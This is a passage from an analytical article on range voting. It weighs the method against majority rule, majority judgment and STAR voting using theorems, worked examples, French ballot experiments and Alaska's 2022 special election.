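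Utilitarians object to the standard itself. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, defines the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility and wants to judge voting rules by how often they elect that candidate. If the scores in the five-voter example measure utility, electing A would be the mistake, because two voters would lose ten points each so that three voters could gain two points each.

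Lehtinen treats the moral importance of strong preferences as obvious, without arguing for it. He also concedes that range voting is so easy to manipulate that few theorists expect it to find the best candidate reliably. His argument is therefore a better defence of the utilitarian standard than of range voting.

Balinski and Laraki give a different reason to doubt majority rule. Suppose three voters score A at 6, 4 and 2 and B at 5, 3 and 9. Two of the three prefer A. But if each candidate's scores are listed from highest to lowest, B has 9, 5 and 3 and A has 6, 4 and 2, so each of B's scores is higher than A's in the same position. They call A's victory under majority rule the "domination paradox". Range voting avoids it, because a candidate whose ordered scores are all higher must have a higher total.

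A set of 737 ballots from a poll before the 2012 French presidential election illustrates the paradox. François Hollande's grades were better than Nicolas Sarkozy's in this sense. The same grades, distributed differently among the voters, could have given Sarkozy a majority of about 60% to 26%, with the remaining voters rejecting both. In fact, Hollande beat Sarkozy head-to-head in both the poll and the election.

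A defender of majority rule can reply that the paradox assumes what is in dispute, that different voters' scores can be compared. Putting the scores in order requires comparing one voter's 5 for B with another voter's 4 for A. If the two voters mean different things by those numbers, B's apparent superiority means little. Unlike adding scores, the paradox doesn't require equal steps between grades, but it does require voters to use the grades in the same way.

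Under majority rule, 51 voters with hardly any preference can impose a result that the other 49 dread. Range voting can prevent this, but its ballots do not record why a voter feels strongly. A score of 0 counts the same whether the voter fears for a livelihood or holds a personal grudge against the candidate.

### What follows for two candidates

The disagreement is sharpest when there are only two candidates, because majorities cannot then form a cycle. The usual argument for majority rule in this case is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. As Balinski and Laraki restate it, majority rule is the only method for two candidates that meets these conditions:

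- Each voter reports only a preference for one candidate or indifference.
- The method accepts every combination of such reports and always gives a result, which may be a tie.
- Exchanging the names of the voters or of the candidates makes no difference to how the method works.
- If A is winning or tied and a voter shifts towards A, then A wins.

The proof is short. If equal numbers of voters prefer A and B, the result must be a tie, because swapping the candidates' names doesn't change the numbers. Any additional supporter then breaks the tie.

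Range voting satisfies the natural equivalents of all these conditions except the one that limits what voters report. May's theorem cannot settle whether strength of preference should count, because that condition excludes this information. May conceded in a footnote that the condition's realism "may be questioned".

Darlington argues that range voting is unacceptable in two-candidate elections. In his example, 98 of 99 voters score A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 99, and the last voter scores A at 0 and B at 99. B wins by one point. A consistent utilitarian has to accept this result if the scores are accurate, since the 98 voters lose 98 points in total and the last voter gains 99.

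But no one can measure an opinion to within a hundredth of the scale, and tiny errors would reverse this result. If just one of the 98 had scored the candidates three points apart instead of one, A would have won. The example is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the scores than to the principle that strong preferences should count.

Darlington starts from majority rule for two candidates and concludes that a rule for more candidates must elect the Condorcet winner, who would beat each of the others one-on-one. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that other candidates don't affect the choice between any two. But Darlington rejects a similar assumption when defending Condorcet methods against the charge that removing a loser can change the winner.

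Darlington imagines a league in which team A beats B in all nine games, B beats C in all nine, and C beats A by five games to four. A has the most wins overall, and he thinks the games against B should still count in choosing between A and C even if B is later disqualified. This league has no Condorcet winner, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But if results involving B can help decide between A and C, a supporter of range voting can argue that voters' scores for a third candidate can help decide between the other two.

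A middle position is to accept majority rule for two candidates but add up scores for three or more. Relative utilitarianism, the method of Dhillon and Mertens, works this way because rescaling each voter's scores to the same range turns a two-candidate contest into a majority vote. With a third candidate, strength of preference counts again, so the Condorcet winner can lose.

Utilitarians may also have a reason to accept majority votes between two options. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, when voting takes effort, a large election under majority rule almost certainly produces the utilitarian outcome. People who care little are more likely to abstain, so turnout reflects strength of preference, which the ballots don't record. This would not apply if everyone had to vote.

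Darlington expects range voting to turn into majority rule in two-candidate elections. He argues that if voters learned that the loser had more supporters than the winner, the losing side would give its candidate the maximum score and the opponent the minimum next time, and the other side would soon do the same.

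## What happens when voters exaggerate, and do they?

Darlington expects voters on the losing side of a range election to exaggerate their scores next time, and they have good reason to. A voter who changes two candidates' scores from 7 and 5 to 10 and 0 has five times as much influence on which of the two wins. The effect on the result depends on how many other voters exaggerate and which candidate they favor.

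### Exaggeration by one camp or by all

In the five-voter example, A is the majority favourite but loses to B because A's three supporters each give B an 8. If two of them lower B's score to 0, A wins by 30 points to 28. B's two supporters can't exaggerate in response, because they already give B a 10 and A a 0.

A majority that agrees on a favourite can always elect that candidate by exaggerating. If more than half the voters give A a 10 and every other candidate a 0, A gets more than half the maximum score and every rival gets less than half. Range voting can therefore pass over a majority favourite only if some of that candidate's supporters give the favourite less than a 10 or a rival more than a 0. Supporters of majority rule will think the exaggeration corrects the result, while utilitarians will think it makes the result worse, provided the original scores were accurate.

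Exaggeration can also defeat a candidate who has both the higher total score and majority support. Suppose 60 voters score X at 7 and Y at 5, while 40 voters score X at 4 and Y at 6. X leads by 580 points to 540, and 60% of voters prefer X.

| Who exaggerates | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 580 | 540 | X |
| Only the 40 | 420 | 700 | Y |
| Only the 60 | 760 | 240 | X |
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | X |

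Each of Y's 40 supporters who switches to 10 for Y and 0 for X shifts the margin eight points toward Y. X's sincere lead is only 40 points, so six exaggerators are enough to elect Y. Once all 40 have exaggerated, 36 of X's 60 supporters must exaggerate too for X to lead again. In an ordinary majority vote, Y's supporters could not change the result this way, because a voter can do no more than vote for the candidate they prefer.

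If the same share of each camp exaggerates, X still wins. When 15% of each camp does so (nine of X's voters and six of Y's), X's lead grows from 40 points to 64. X could lose if a larger share of Y's camp exaggerates, for example if Y's party explains the arithmetic to its supporters and X's party tells its supporters to grade honestly.

### The best ballot in a large election

The most effective ballot is obvious when there are two candidates, but with three or more, a voter also has to decide how to score the candidates between their favorite and least favorite.

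A single ballot matters only when two candidates are almost level at the top. Let p(i, j) be the chance that one extra point between candidates i and j changes which of them wins. In a large election, a three-point gap between them is three times as likely to change the winner as a one-point gap. If sᵢ is the voter's score for i, and uᵢ is how much the voter values a win for i, then the expected benefit of the ballot is the sum, over all pairs of candidates, of

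p(i, j) × (sᵢ − sⱼ) × (uᵢ − uⱼ).

One more point for i therefore changes the expected benefit by the sum, over all of i's rivals j, of

p(i, j) × (uᵢ − uⱼ).

This sum contains no scores, so the tenth point for a candidate is worth as much as the first. The voter should therefore give the maximum score if the sum is positive and the minimum if it is negative. A middle score does equally well only if the sum is zero.

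A voter who values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0 should score B according to which ties are likely. If a tie between A and B is as likely as a tie between B and C, each point for B is worth (6 − 10) + (6 − 0) = 2, in units of the chance of a B–C tie, so the voter should give B a 10. If a tie between A and B is twice as likely as one between B and C, each point is worth 2 × (6 − 10) + (6 − 0) = −2, and the voter should give B a 0. The honest score of 6 is as good as the others only if a tie between A and B is 1.5 times as likely as one between B and C.

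For the voter's favourite, every term in the sum is positive, so the favourite always gets the maximum score, while the least-liked candidate always gets the minimum. Always giving the favourite full support is an advantage over plurality, where a supporter of a hopeless candidate may have to vote for someone else to have any influence.

Every term in the calculation includes the chance of a decisive tie, which is tiny in a large electorate, so a voter who enjoys giving B an accurate 6 loses almost nothing by doing so. But if thousands of voters on one side do the same, their side can lose the election as a result.

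### When range voting becomes approval voting

If strategic voters use only the ends of the scale, the steps in between should not matter to them. Dhillon and Mertens had already remarked that voters under their method would give every candidate 0 or 1, except perhaps in very small groups. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, turned this idea into a theorem about equilibria. In their equilibria, each voter's ballot is the best reply to shared beliefs about which ties are likely, and those beliefs fit the expected totals.

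Their theorem covers rules that add up points. They call a ballot "extremal" if it gives at least two candidates different scores and is not an average of other permitted ballots. With three candidates and scores from 0 to 10, the ballot 10, 5, 0 is not extremal, because it is halfway between 10, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0. If two rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of units, every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same beliefs about ties and the same likely winners.

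The extremal ballots under approval voting are all the combinations of 0s and 1s except those that give every candidate the same score. On a 0 to 10 scale, they are the same combinations with 10s in place of the 1s. Range voting with any finite number of steps is therefore equivalent to approval voting in this model.

Middle scores can still appear under the theorem, because voters for whom every score is equally good may all write a 5. But if half of them wrote 10 and the other half 0, the expected totals would be the same, so the middle scores add no new outcomes. By the same reasoning, if the designers of a rule that adds points keep allowing more kinds of ballot while holding the maximum score fixed, they eventually arrive at a rule equivalent to approval voting.

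Núñez and Laslier also show that the result fails in small electorates. In their example, seven voters score three candidates 0, 1 or 2. One of the voters values Y at 6, Z at 1 and X at 0. The other six voters' scores add up to 6 for X, 5 for Z, and either 2, 3 or 4 for Y, each with a probability of one third. The voter gives X nothing and Y the full 2 points, which brings Y to 4, 5 or 6, and must then choose a score for Z:

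- With 2 points, Z reaches 7 and wins, which is worth 1 to the voter.
- With 0 points, Z stays at 5. X wins unless Y reaches 6 and ties with X. If a fair draw settles the tie, the expected value is again 1.
- With 1 point, Z reaches 6 and ties with X, and in one case out of three Y joins the tie. The expected value is about 1.11.

The middle score is best because the first point for Z helps the voter and the second hurts them. In a committee, one ballot can change which candidates are close to winning, so each added point can have a different value. A public election with thousands of voters is much closer to the model in which only extreme scores matter.

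### Following the polls

The remaining question is which candidates should get the maximum. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, found a simple answer for approval voting. The voter needs to know only which candidate is likely to win and which is likely to come second. The voter then approves:

- every candidate they like better than the expected winner;
- the expected winner, if they like that candidate better than the expected runner-up;
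- nobody else.

Laslier called this strategy the "leader rule" in the published version, *The Leader Rule* (2009). According to the eigenletter, a personal newsletter, Rob LeGrand had found it independently in 2002.

The rule follows from which ties are likely. Laslier assumes that every approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. In a very large electorate, three-way ties then become negligible compared with two-way ties. For any candidate other than the leader, a decisive tie with the leader also becomes far more likely than one with anyone else. One term in the sum above is therefore much larger than the others, so the voter only has to compare that candidate with the leader. The leader's most likely tie is with the runner-up, so the voter compares the leader with the runner-up.

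If everyone follows the rule and the result confirms the poll, the winner is the Condorcet winner. Every voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so those two candidates' approval shares add up to 100% and the leader has more than half. Voters approve any other candidate only if they prefer that candidate to the leader, and they always do so in that case. The runner-up's share is below half and no other candidate's is higher, so the leader beats everyone head-to-head.

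This can change the result of a range election, as in the nine-voter example, where sincere scores elect A over the Condorcet winner C. Four voters rank the candidates A, C, B, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If a large electorate has the same proportions and a poll puts A first and C second, the first group approves only A, the second approves B and C, and the third approves only C. Voters give 10 to each candidate they approve and 0 to the rest, so C wins with 50 points to A's 40 and B's 30 for every nine voters. When the next poll puts C ahead of A, nobody has a reason to change their ballot.

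Strategic voters can thus make range voting behave like a Condorcet method. This answers part of the majoritarian objection, but these ballots depend only on the order of each voter's preferences, so range voting no longer has the feature that attracts utilitarians. Candidate A, for example, loses despite having the highest sincere total.

Laslier's result has demanding assumptions. It requires that voters care only about who wins and are never indifferent between two candidates, that the polls show a clear first and second place, and that there is a Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, a majority of voters prefer some rival to whichever candidate leads the polls, so that rival overtakes the leader and the lead keeps changing.

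The assumption about recording errors matters too. If voters are instead uncertain about who will turn out, the candidates' totals are no longer independent, since anyone who approves two candidates raises both totals by voting. In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) proved for a model of this kind, with approval voting and three candidates, that the Condorcet winner wins in at least one equilibrium (provided every possible ranking has some supporters), but not necessarily in all of them.

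They then simulated campaigns in 10,000 randomly generated electorates. Each campaign began with a random poll, and after each new poll some voters switched to their best ballot. When there was a Condorcet winner, approval voting elected that candidate 99.96% of the time, compared with 66.1% under plurality. Plurality did worse because voters converged on whichever two candidates led the opening poll, even if the Condorcet winner was not one of them. When there was no Condorcet winner, approval voting settled on a stable result in only 19.3% of cases.

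In these simulations, about a third of voters decided whether to approve their second choice based on how much they liked that candidate, so strength of preference still had some influence. Approval voting also kept its advantage over plurality when half the voters ignored the polls and approved only their favourite. But the electorates were artificial and the polls had no sampling error. Real voters have much poorer information about who has a chance of winning.

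### Two allies and a common opponent

Poor information is most dangerous when a majority has two acceptable candidates. Suppose P and Q are allies and R is their opponent:

| Voters | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 29 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 542 | 538 | 400 |

P wins narrowly with sincere scores. But if one of Q's supporters cuts P from 8 to 0, Q wins by 538 to 534. P's supporters can retaliate by cutting Q. Once 18 voters in each camp have cut the other camp's candidate to 0, R wins, although 60% of voters rank R last. If all 60 supporters of P and Q do this, R wins with 400 points to P's 310 and Q's 290.

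Each camp would like the other to give way. Polls can settle which one does if they clearly show one ally in front and R second. If P is in front, Q's supporters should give P a 10 to keep R out, while P's supporters don't need to help Q. P then wins with 600 points to R's 400. But if the polls put Q in front, Q wins with 600 points by the same reasoning, even though P is the Condorcet winner.

This doesn't contradict Laslier's theorem, because the theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent between two candidates, and R's 40 supporters are indifferent between P and Q. If they slightly preferred P, they would give P a 10 as soon as Q took the lead, and P would overtake Q. In a bitter contest between two blocs, though, many voters may see no difference between the candidates on the other side.

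A scale with middle scores may help in practice. If everyone in the majority gives the less-liked ally a 5, P gets 455 points and Q gets 445, and both stay ahead of R. To get the same result under approval voting, about half of each camp would have to approve both allies and the other half only one, but voters wouldn't know which half they were in. The large-election calculation doesn't include this benefit because it is based on each voter acting alone.

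Plurality does worse in the same situation, because the majority must unite behind one candidate to win. Durand and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Forsythe and colleagues in which the Condorcet loser beat a divided majority less often under approval voting than under plurality.

### How French voters filled in their ballots

In two experiments held alongside French presidential elections, voters filled their score ballots with many scores between the top and bottom. If they had followed the large-election calculation, they would have given almost only top and bottom scores.

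In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (2017), Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues describe an experiment on 22 April 2012, the day of the first round of the French presidential election. They invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to try other ways of voting on the ten official candidates, and 2,340 accepted. Every participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot. The score scale was 0, 1, 2 at one station in Saint-Étienne; −1, 0, 1 at two stations in Louvigny, near Caen; and 0 to 20 at two in Strasbourg.

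On the 0 to 20 scale, 41.8% of all grades were 0, including those for candidates whom voters left blank. Only 2.9% were 20, so more than half lay between the extremes. With ten candidates on each ballot, there were about three 20s for every ten ballots, so at least seven voters in ten gave nobody the top grade.

French schools mark pupils out of 20, with 10 as the usual pass mark, and the voters seem to have used the scale in the same way. After 0, the most common grade was 10, which made up 9.9% of all grades, followed by 5 and 15. About two thirds of all grades were multiples of five. The researchers suggest that nine grades would suit most voters better than 21.

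The long scale also produced more contradictions. On 8.9% of the Strasbourg ballot pairs, a voter approved one candidate and rejected another but gave the rejected one a higher grade. The figure was below 4% on both three-point scales. Most of the Strasbourg contradictions were small, which fits with voters finding it hard to place ten candidates on such a fine scale.

In 2017, Baujard and colleagues ran a new experiment that allowed a cleaner comparison of scales by assigning them at random within each location. In 2012, different towns had used different scales, so the researchers had to correct for the towns' different politics. Voters in the 2017 experiment took part just after casting their official ballots. As in 2012, each also filled in an approval ballot.

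| Location | Participants | Voters invited | Scales compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hérouville-Saint-Clair | 661 | 1,180 | 0 to 3; 0 to 5 |
| Strasbourg | 1,016 | 1,874 | 0 to 2; −1 to 1; 0 to 3; −1 to 2 |

Few of the Hérouville voters gave only the lowest and highest scores, which is the best strategy according to the theory. On the 0 to 3 scale, 11.7% of ballots contained only 0s and 3s, and on the 0 to 5 scale, 4.5% contained only 0s and 5s. These figures cover all eleven candidates, and a strategic voter might exaggerate only about those with a chance of winning. For the five main candidates alone, however, the shares were still only 18% and 8.7%.

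Many voters did not even use both ends of the scale. On the 0 to 3 scale, 83.5% gave both the highest and the lowest score, and on the 0 to 5 scale, 65% did. Nearly everyone gave at least one candidate the lowest score, so about a third of voters on the 0 to 5 scale gave no candidate a 5.

Baujard and colleagues count this against long scales, because voters who express measured opinions have less power than those who use the extremes. Approval voting avoids the problem, since anyone who distinguishes between two candidates has to use both grades. The reply that cautious voters choose to give up influence is weaker if they do not realize they are doing so.

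Voters were much less moderate about candidates they rejected. Only 7% of those who did not approve Marine Le Pen gave her a middle grade, whichever scale they had. For Emmanuel Macron, the figures were 40% on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer. A 0 for Le Pen may honestly express dislike, so frequent bottom grades don't by themselves prove exaggeration.

The study offers only weak evidence on whether some candidates' supporters exaggerate more than others. On the 0 to 5 scale, 73% of those who approved Macron gave him a middle grade, compared with 58% for the conservative François Fillon and 59% for Le Pen. This would give those who approved Fillon or Le Pen somewhat more weight per voter. But the 0 to 3 scale showed no such pattern, and fewer than 40 of the voters who used the 0 to 5 scale approved Le Pen.

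### Did the scale change the order of the candidates?

The French voters used the scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 differently, although a strategic voter would treat them as identical because adding one point to every score cannot change the winner. In 2012, on the 0, 1, 2 scale, 52.9% of voters gave at least one candidate they approved the middle grade and gave no approved candidate the lowest. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 72.7% gave every candidate they approved the top grade. Voters seem to have taken a positive number as the sign of support, and the −1, 0, 1 scale has only one positive number.

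François Hollande came first on every scale in 2012, but Le Pen fell from fifth on the 0, 1, 2 scale to eighth on the −1, 0, 1 scale. This was partly because a blank counted as 0 on every scale, which is the lowest grade on the first of these scales and the middle grade on the second. Little-known candidates, whom many voters skipped, therefore gained automatically on the negative scale. Blanks don't explain the whole difference, because some candidates also received more top grades. Jean-Luc Mélenchon's share of them rose from 24% to 34%.

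In 2017 a blank always counted as the lowest grade, so a voter who wanted to give a candidate 0 rather than −1 had to mark it deliberately. Minor candidates still did better on the −1, 0, 1 scale than on the 0, 1, 2 scale. After one point is added to every score on the first scale to make the two comparable, Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.37 rather than 0.14, and François Asselineau 0.36 rather than 0.20. Le Pen's averages were close, at 0.18 and 0.15. Many voters apparently saw no reason to give −1 to a candidate they hardly knew.

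The negative grade also coincided with a different leader in Strasbourg. Mélenchon led on the 0, 1, 2 scale and Benoît Hamon on the −1, 0, 1 scale. Chance could easily explain the difference, since each group had about 250 voters and Hamon was ahead by only 0.07 points. Mélenchon led on both four-point scales.

The number of grades mattered less. In Hérouville, after the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national vote, Macron, Mélenchon and Hamon took the first three places under approval voting and on both longer scales. The only change in the ranking was that Le Pen passed Fillon for fourth place on the 0 to 5 scale. On a longer scale, some approvals became middle grades, which lowered a candidate's average, but some rejections did too, which raised it. For the main candidates, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

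### Would voters learn to exaggerate?

Baujard and colleagues interpret the middle grades as a sign that voters want to express an opinion. On this reading, many voters refuse to give a high grade to a candidate they think doesn't deserve it, even if that candidate is their favourite. The theory can accommodate such voters, because each of them gives up so little by grading honestly, but the assumption that voters care only about who wins fails.

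Sylvain Spinelli heads Vote de valeur, a French association that campaigns for a scale from −2 to +2. In an interview that Baujard and colleagues quote, Spinelli compares voters who don't use the ends of the scale to people who abstain "just a bit". Spinelli also admits that some voters may confuse voting with marking schoolwork, where a teacher has no reason to prefer extreme grades. If that confusion explains much of the moderate scoring, a clear instruction on the ballot could correct it.

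Nothing was at stake in either experiment, and the participants were volunteers using an unfamiliar rule. Conservative voters were under-represented in 2012. Parties had no reason to tell their supporters how to grade candidates, as they surely would in a binding election. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the rule.

The ballots also cannot show how far any voter departed from a sincere score. In 2012 the researchers avoided asking for voters' "true opinion" and told them to treat the experimental ballot as a real vote, so a 4 out of 5 might be an honest 4 or an inflated 3. The experiments do show that most people don't reduce a range ballot to approval voting the first time they use one. But Darlington predicted what they would do after losing an election that way, which a single trial with no consequences cannot test.

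## Would a median or a final runoff improve on the sum?

Two rules keep the rating ballot but change the count, so that the majority has more influence and voters gain less by exaggerating. Majority judgment elects the candidate with the highest median grade. STAR voting adds up the scores, as range voting does, and then holds a majority vote between the two candidates with the highest totals. In the five-voter example, both rules elect A, while range voting elects B.

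### How majority judgment works

Balinski and Laraki designed majority judgment for grades in words, such as "Excellent", "Good" and "To Reject". Counters sort each candidate's grades from highest to lowest and take the middle one, the median. In the five-voter example, A's scores of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0 have a median of 10, B's scores of 10, 10, 8, 8 and 8 have a median of 8, and C's median is 0.

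With only a few grades available, candidates often share a median. The counters then remove one median grade from each tied candidate, find the new medians, and repeat until these differ. If the number of grades is even, the lower of the two in the middle counts. In 2015 a jury of six at a Paris-Dauphine research laboratory used the rule to rank applicants for doctoral fellowships. Two of the applicants, here called M and N, had these grades:

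- M: Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Very Good, Very Good, Good.
- N: Excellent, Excellent, Very Good, Very Good, Good, Passable.

M and N both have a median of Very Good. Removing one Very Good from each doesn't change either median. Removing a second lowers N's median to Good but not M's, so M ranks higher, even though three jurors preferred N and only two preferred M.

A shortcut gives the same result in large electorates. When two candidates have the same median, the counters find the share of voters who graded each candidate above it and the share who graded each candidate below it. If the largest of these four shares is of voters who graded a candidate above the median, that candidate wins, and if it is of voters who graded a candidate below the median, that candidate loses.

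In the French poll of 737 ballots from 2012, Hollande and Bayrou both had a median of Good. Hollande had 45.05% of grades above Good and 43.28% below, while Bayrou had 34.06% above and 40.71% below. Hollande won because the largest of these shares was his 45.05% above Good. If 2% of voters had lowered his grade to Good, the largest share would have been his 43.28% below, and Bayrou would have won.

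### Do medians blunt exaggeration?

Under range voting, a voter who exaggerates can raise B's average and lower A's. Using medians limits this, because a voter who already grades B above B's median cannot raise that median by grading B higher.

Balinski and Laraki also prove that if A is ahead, no single voter who prefers B can both raise B's result and lower A's. A voter can raise B's median only if their grade for B is at or below it. Because they grade A lower than B, and A's median is at least as high as B's, their grade for A is already below A's median, and lowering it further does not change that median.

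The median protects completely against exaggeration by Y's supporters in the earlier example where 60 voters scored X at 7 and Y at 5, and 40 scored X at 4 and Y at 6. Under range voting, Y wins if six of the 40 exaggerate. Under majority judgment, X's median stays at 7 and Y's at 5 even if all 40 score Y at 10 and X at 0.

The example works because the two candidates are "polarized", meaning that if one voter scores X higher than a second voter does, the first scores Y no higher than the second does. Balinski and Laraki prove that, given enough grades and no ties, the median result for such a pair always matches the majority vote, so exaggeration cannot change it. They argue that voters are most tempted to exaggerate in these contests, but concede that completely polarized pairs are rare. In the 2012 poll, about 47% of voters fitted the pattern for Hollande and Sarkozy.

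Darlington tests a pair of candidates, A and B, that is not polarized. In the model, 99 voters are spread along a left-right line in a bell-shaped distribution, with A at the centre and B half a standard deviation to the right. Each voter's rating falls with the candidate's distance, so voters at either end rate both candidates low. A wins by 59 votes to 40 and has the higher mean and median rating. If the voters furthest to the right exaggerate their ratings in B's favour, five of them are enough to elect B under range voting, compared with six when the median is used.

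As the theorem requires, no single voter in this example can move both medians in B's favour. But 30 of B's 40 supporters can move one of them, and a few acting together can change the result. Darlington repeated the test with six grades and the tie-break, and B again won when six voters exaggerated.

Balinski and Laraki reply that widespread exaggeration can at worst produce the majority's choice. That is true if both sides exaggerate, but in Darlington's example only a few voters on one side exaggerate, and they defeat a candidate whom the majority prefers.

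Other evidence favours medians more clearly. Balinski and Laraki report that when researchers drew simulated electorates from real experimental ballots, majority judgment resisted manipulation better than plurality, approval voting, the Borda count or adding points. In one figure-skating competition, if officials had added up the scores, any one of the nine judges could have obtained exactly the order they wanted by changing only their own scores. Medians would have left far fewer opportunities for manipulation. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, still presents this resistance as a main argument for majority judgment.

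Balinski and Laraki also doubt that voters will use only the extreme grades when the stakes are real. When 16 members of a university council graded three students for a fellowship on a scale of A, B and C, just five used only As and Cs. But middle grades can be good strategy in a group that small, so this is weak evidence about how people would vote in a public election.

### What the median leaves out

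Majority judgment can overrule an almost unanimous electorate. Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, describes 21 pupils choosing between a high ropes course and a zoo. Ballots like these fit the example:

| Pupils | Ropes course | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 keen | Cool! | Nice |
| 10 reluctant | Ok | Help, no! |
| 1 neutral | Ok | Nice |
| Median | Ok | Nice |

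The zoo wins, although 20 of the 21 pupils prefer the ropes course. If one keen pupil stays home, the zoo has ten grades of "Nice" and ten of "Help, no!", so its median drops to "Help, no!" and the ropes course wins. The keen pupil therefore gets a worse result by voting.

Darlington gives a similar example in which B wins on median grade even though 98 of 99 voters prefer A. Half of those 98 grade both candidates near the top of a six-point scale and half near the bottom, so the last voter's grades, which fall in the middle, become both medians. On the same ballots, range voting would elect A by 395 points to 298, so in this example the majority fares worse under the median than under the sum.

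According to Kemm, turning out to vote can never backfire in this way if there are only three grades. Balinski and Laraki defend longer scales by arguing that the problem is less likely than a tie in an ordinary majority vote, and that Condorcet methods have it too. Range voting, however, avoids it. *Deepest Voting* (2021) proves that, in a family of rules that includes the median and the mean, only the mean avoids this problem and the related one in which a candidate wins two districts but loses when they merge.

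Laslier objects to the principle itself in *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (2018), arguing that choosing the best median means finding the half of the electorate that is easiest to satisfy and neglecting the other half. In the five-voter example, A's median is 10 because three voters give A a 10, and it would still be 10 if the other two raised their scores for A from 0 to 9.

Ignoring these scores also makes the median less reliable when everyone is sincere. Darlington placed A at the centre of the same bell-shaped distribution of voters, which made A the better candidate, and B between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations away. He then drew random samples of 15, 55 or 95 voters and ran 10,000 trials for each of the 15 combinations of sample size and distance, comparing majority vote with exact median ratings.

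The majority vote did better than the medians in all 15 combinations. With 95 voters and B at 0.5, it correctly chose A in 1,532 trials in which the medians chose B, and the reverse happened in 94. The gap was smallest with 15 voters and B at 0.1, where the figures were 2,106 and 1,716.

In the 99-voter version of this model, A leads by 59 votes to 40, but the two medians differ by only about 0.08 on ratings that run from 0.17 to 3, a gap that chance variation in the sample can easily reverse. Darlington did not test range voting here, but it probably would not share this weakness. With B at 0.5, about four voters in five rate the candidates exactly half a point apart, in one direction or the other, so the totals would largely follow the majority.

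### STAR voting: a majority vote between the top two

STAR stands for "Score Then Automatic Runoff". Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) describe the method in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*. Voters give each candidate from zero to five stars, and the two candidates with the most stars become finalists. The runoff doesn't require a second election. Each ballot counts as one vote for the finalist given more stars on it, or as no preference if both finalists have the same number.

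In the five-voter example, B and A reach the final with 44 and 30 points, and A wins by 3 to 2. In the nine-voter example, range voting elects A with 50 points, but under STAR, A faces the Condorcet winner C, who has 41 points, in the final and loses by 5 to 4. If there are only two candidates, both reach the final, so STAR is majority rule.

STAR can never elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner must beat the other finalist head-to-head and a Condorcet loser beats nobody. But a Condorcet winner has to reach the final first, and may not. Suppose 12 voters give these stars:

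| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 53 | 35 | 36 |

Y is the majority favourite, but misses the final by one point. X then beats Z by 12 to 0.

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 shows how a final runoff could help a Condorcet winner. Mary Peltola won by instant runoff after Nick Begich was eliminated with the fewest first choices. But according to the ballots, Begich would have won head to head against both Peltola, by 87,859 to 79,451, and Sarah Palin, by 101,217 to 63,618. Clelland (2023) concludes in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR.

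Clelland assumes that voters would give their first choice five stars, their last choice none and any second choice at least one. If every second choice got exactly one star, Peltola would have about 398,000 points, Begich 351,000 and Palin 327,000. Range voting would elect Peltola, while STAR would hold a final between Peltola and Begich, which Begich would win. Second choices would have to average about 1.8 stars for Begich to win under range voting.

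The STAR result is not quite secure, though. If Begich supporters whose second choice was Palin gave her two stars, and all other second choices got one star, Palin would take Begich's place in the final and lose to Peltola.

### Tactics before the final

The final runoff gives voters a reason not to exaggerate every score to the maximum or minimum. Someone who gives two candidates five stars each has no say between them if both become finalists. A voter who would score three candidates 5, 5, 0 under range voting may therefore prefer 5, 4, 0, which gives the second candidate one point less in the scoring round but keeps a full vote in the final.

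But voters can now also try to choose their favourite's opponent in the final. Suppose a thirteenth voter joins the 12 above and sincerely gives X five stars, Y three and Z none. Y overtakes Z by 38 points to 36, reaches the final and beats X by 7 votes to 6. If the new voter had stayed at home or given Y no stars, X would have faced Z and won.

A voter may even have reason to give their favourite a lower score. If the favourite would lose the runoff but the second choice would win it, the voter gains by helping the second choice take the favourite's place.

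Parties can also exploit the final. If a candidate D, similar to B, replaces C in the five-voter example and scores 7 from each of A's supporters and 9 from each of B's, D's total is 39. B and D then reach the final, which B wins, while A is eliminated with 30 points despite being the majority favourite. A party that expects its candidate to lose the final could try to fill both places with its own candidates.

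No rule of this type can prevent such tactics entirely. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) studies a close relative of STAR, in which approvals select two finalists and a majority vote decides between them. If such a rule never elects a candidate when everyone prefers another, then in some elections a voter can replace a winner they disapprove of with one they approve of by misreporting their views.

Wolk and colleagues simulate 10,000 electorates, each with 101 voters and six candidates, and measure a tactic's average gain to the voter whose switch to it changes the result. A score of 100% would mean that the tactic always replaced an average candidate with that voter's favourite. Under STAR, exaggerating scores while keeping one's true order gains 2%. The best tactic under approval voting gains 10%, and abandoning one's favourite under plurality gains 14%. Under STAR, marking down one's favourite,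 or scoring a strong rival below a weaker candidate one likes less, harms the voter on average.

These averages suggest that the tactic in the 13-voter example is not worth the risk for a voter who has only rough polls. They do not cover a party that runs a second candidate so that it can take both places in the final. Wolk and colleagues also found STAR to be among the best rules they tested for simulated voter satisfaction. Wolk heads the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR, although the paper says that Quinn began the simulations hoping to find support for rules closer to majority judgment.

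### Property by property

The table compares the three rules when voters' scores stay fixed and the scale has more than three grades.

| Property | Range voting | Majority judgment | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority favourite always wins | no | no | no |
| A Condorcet loser never wins | no | no | yes |
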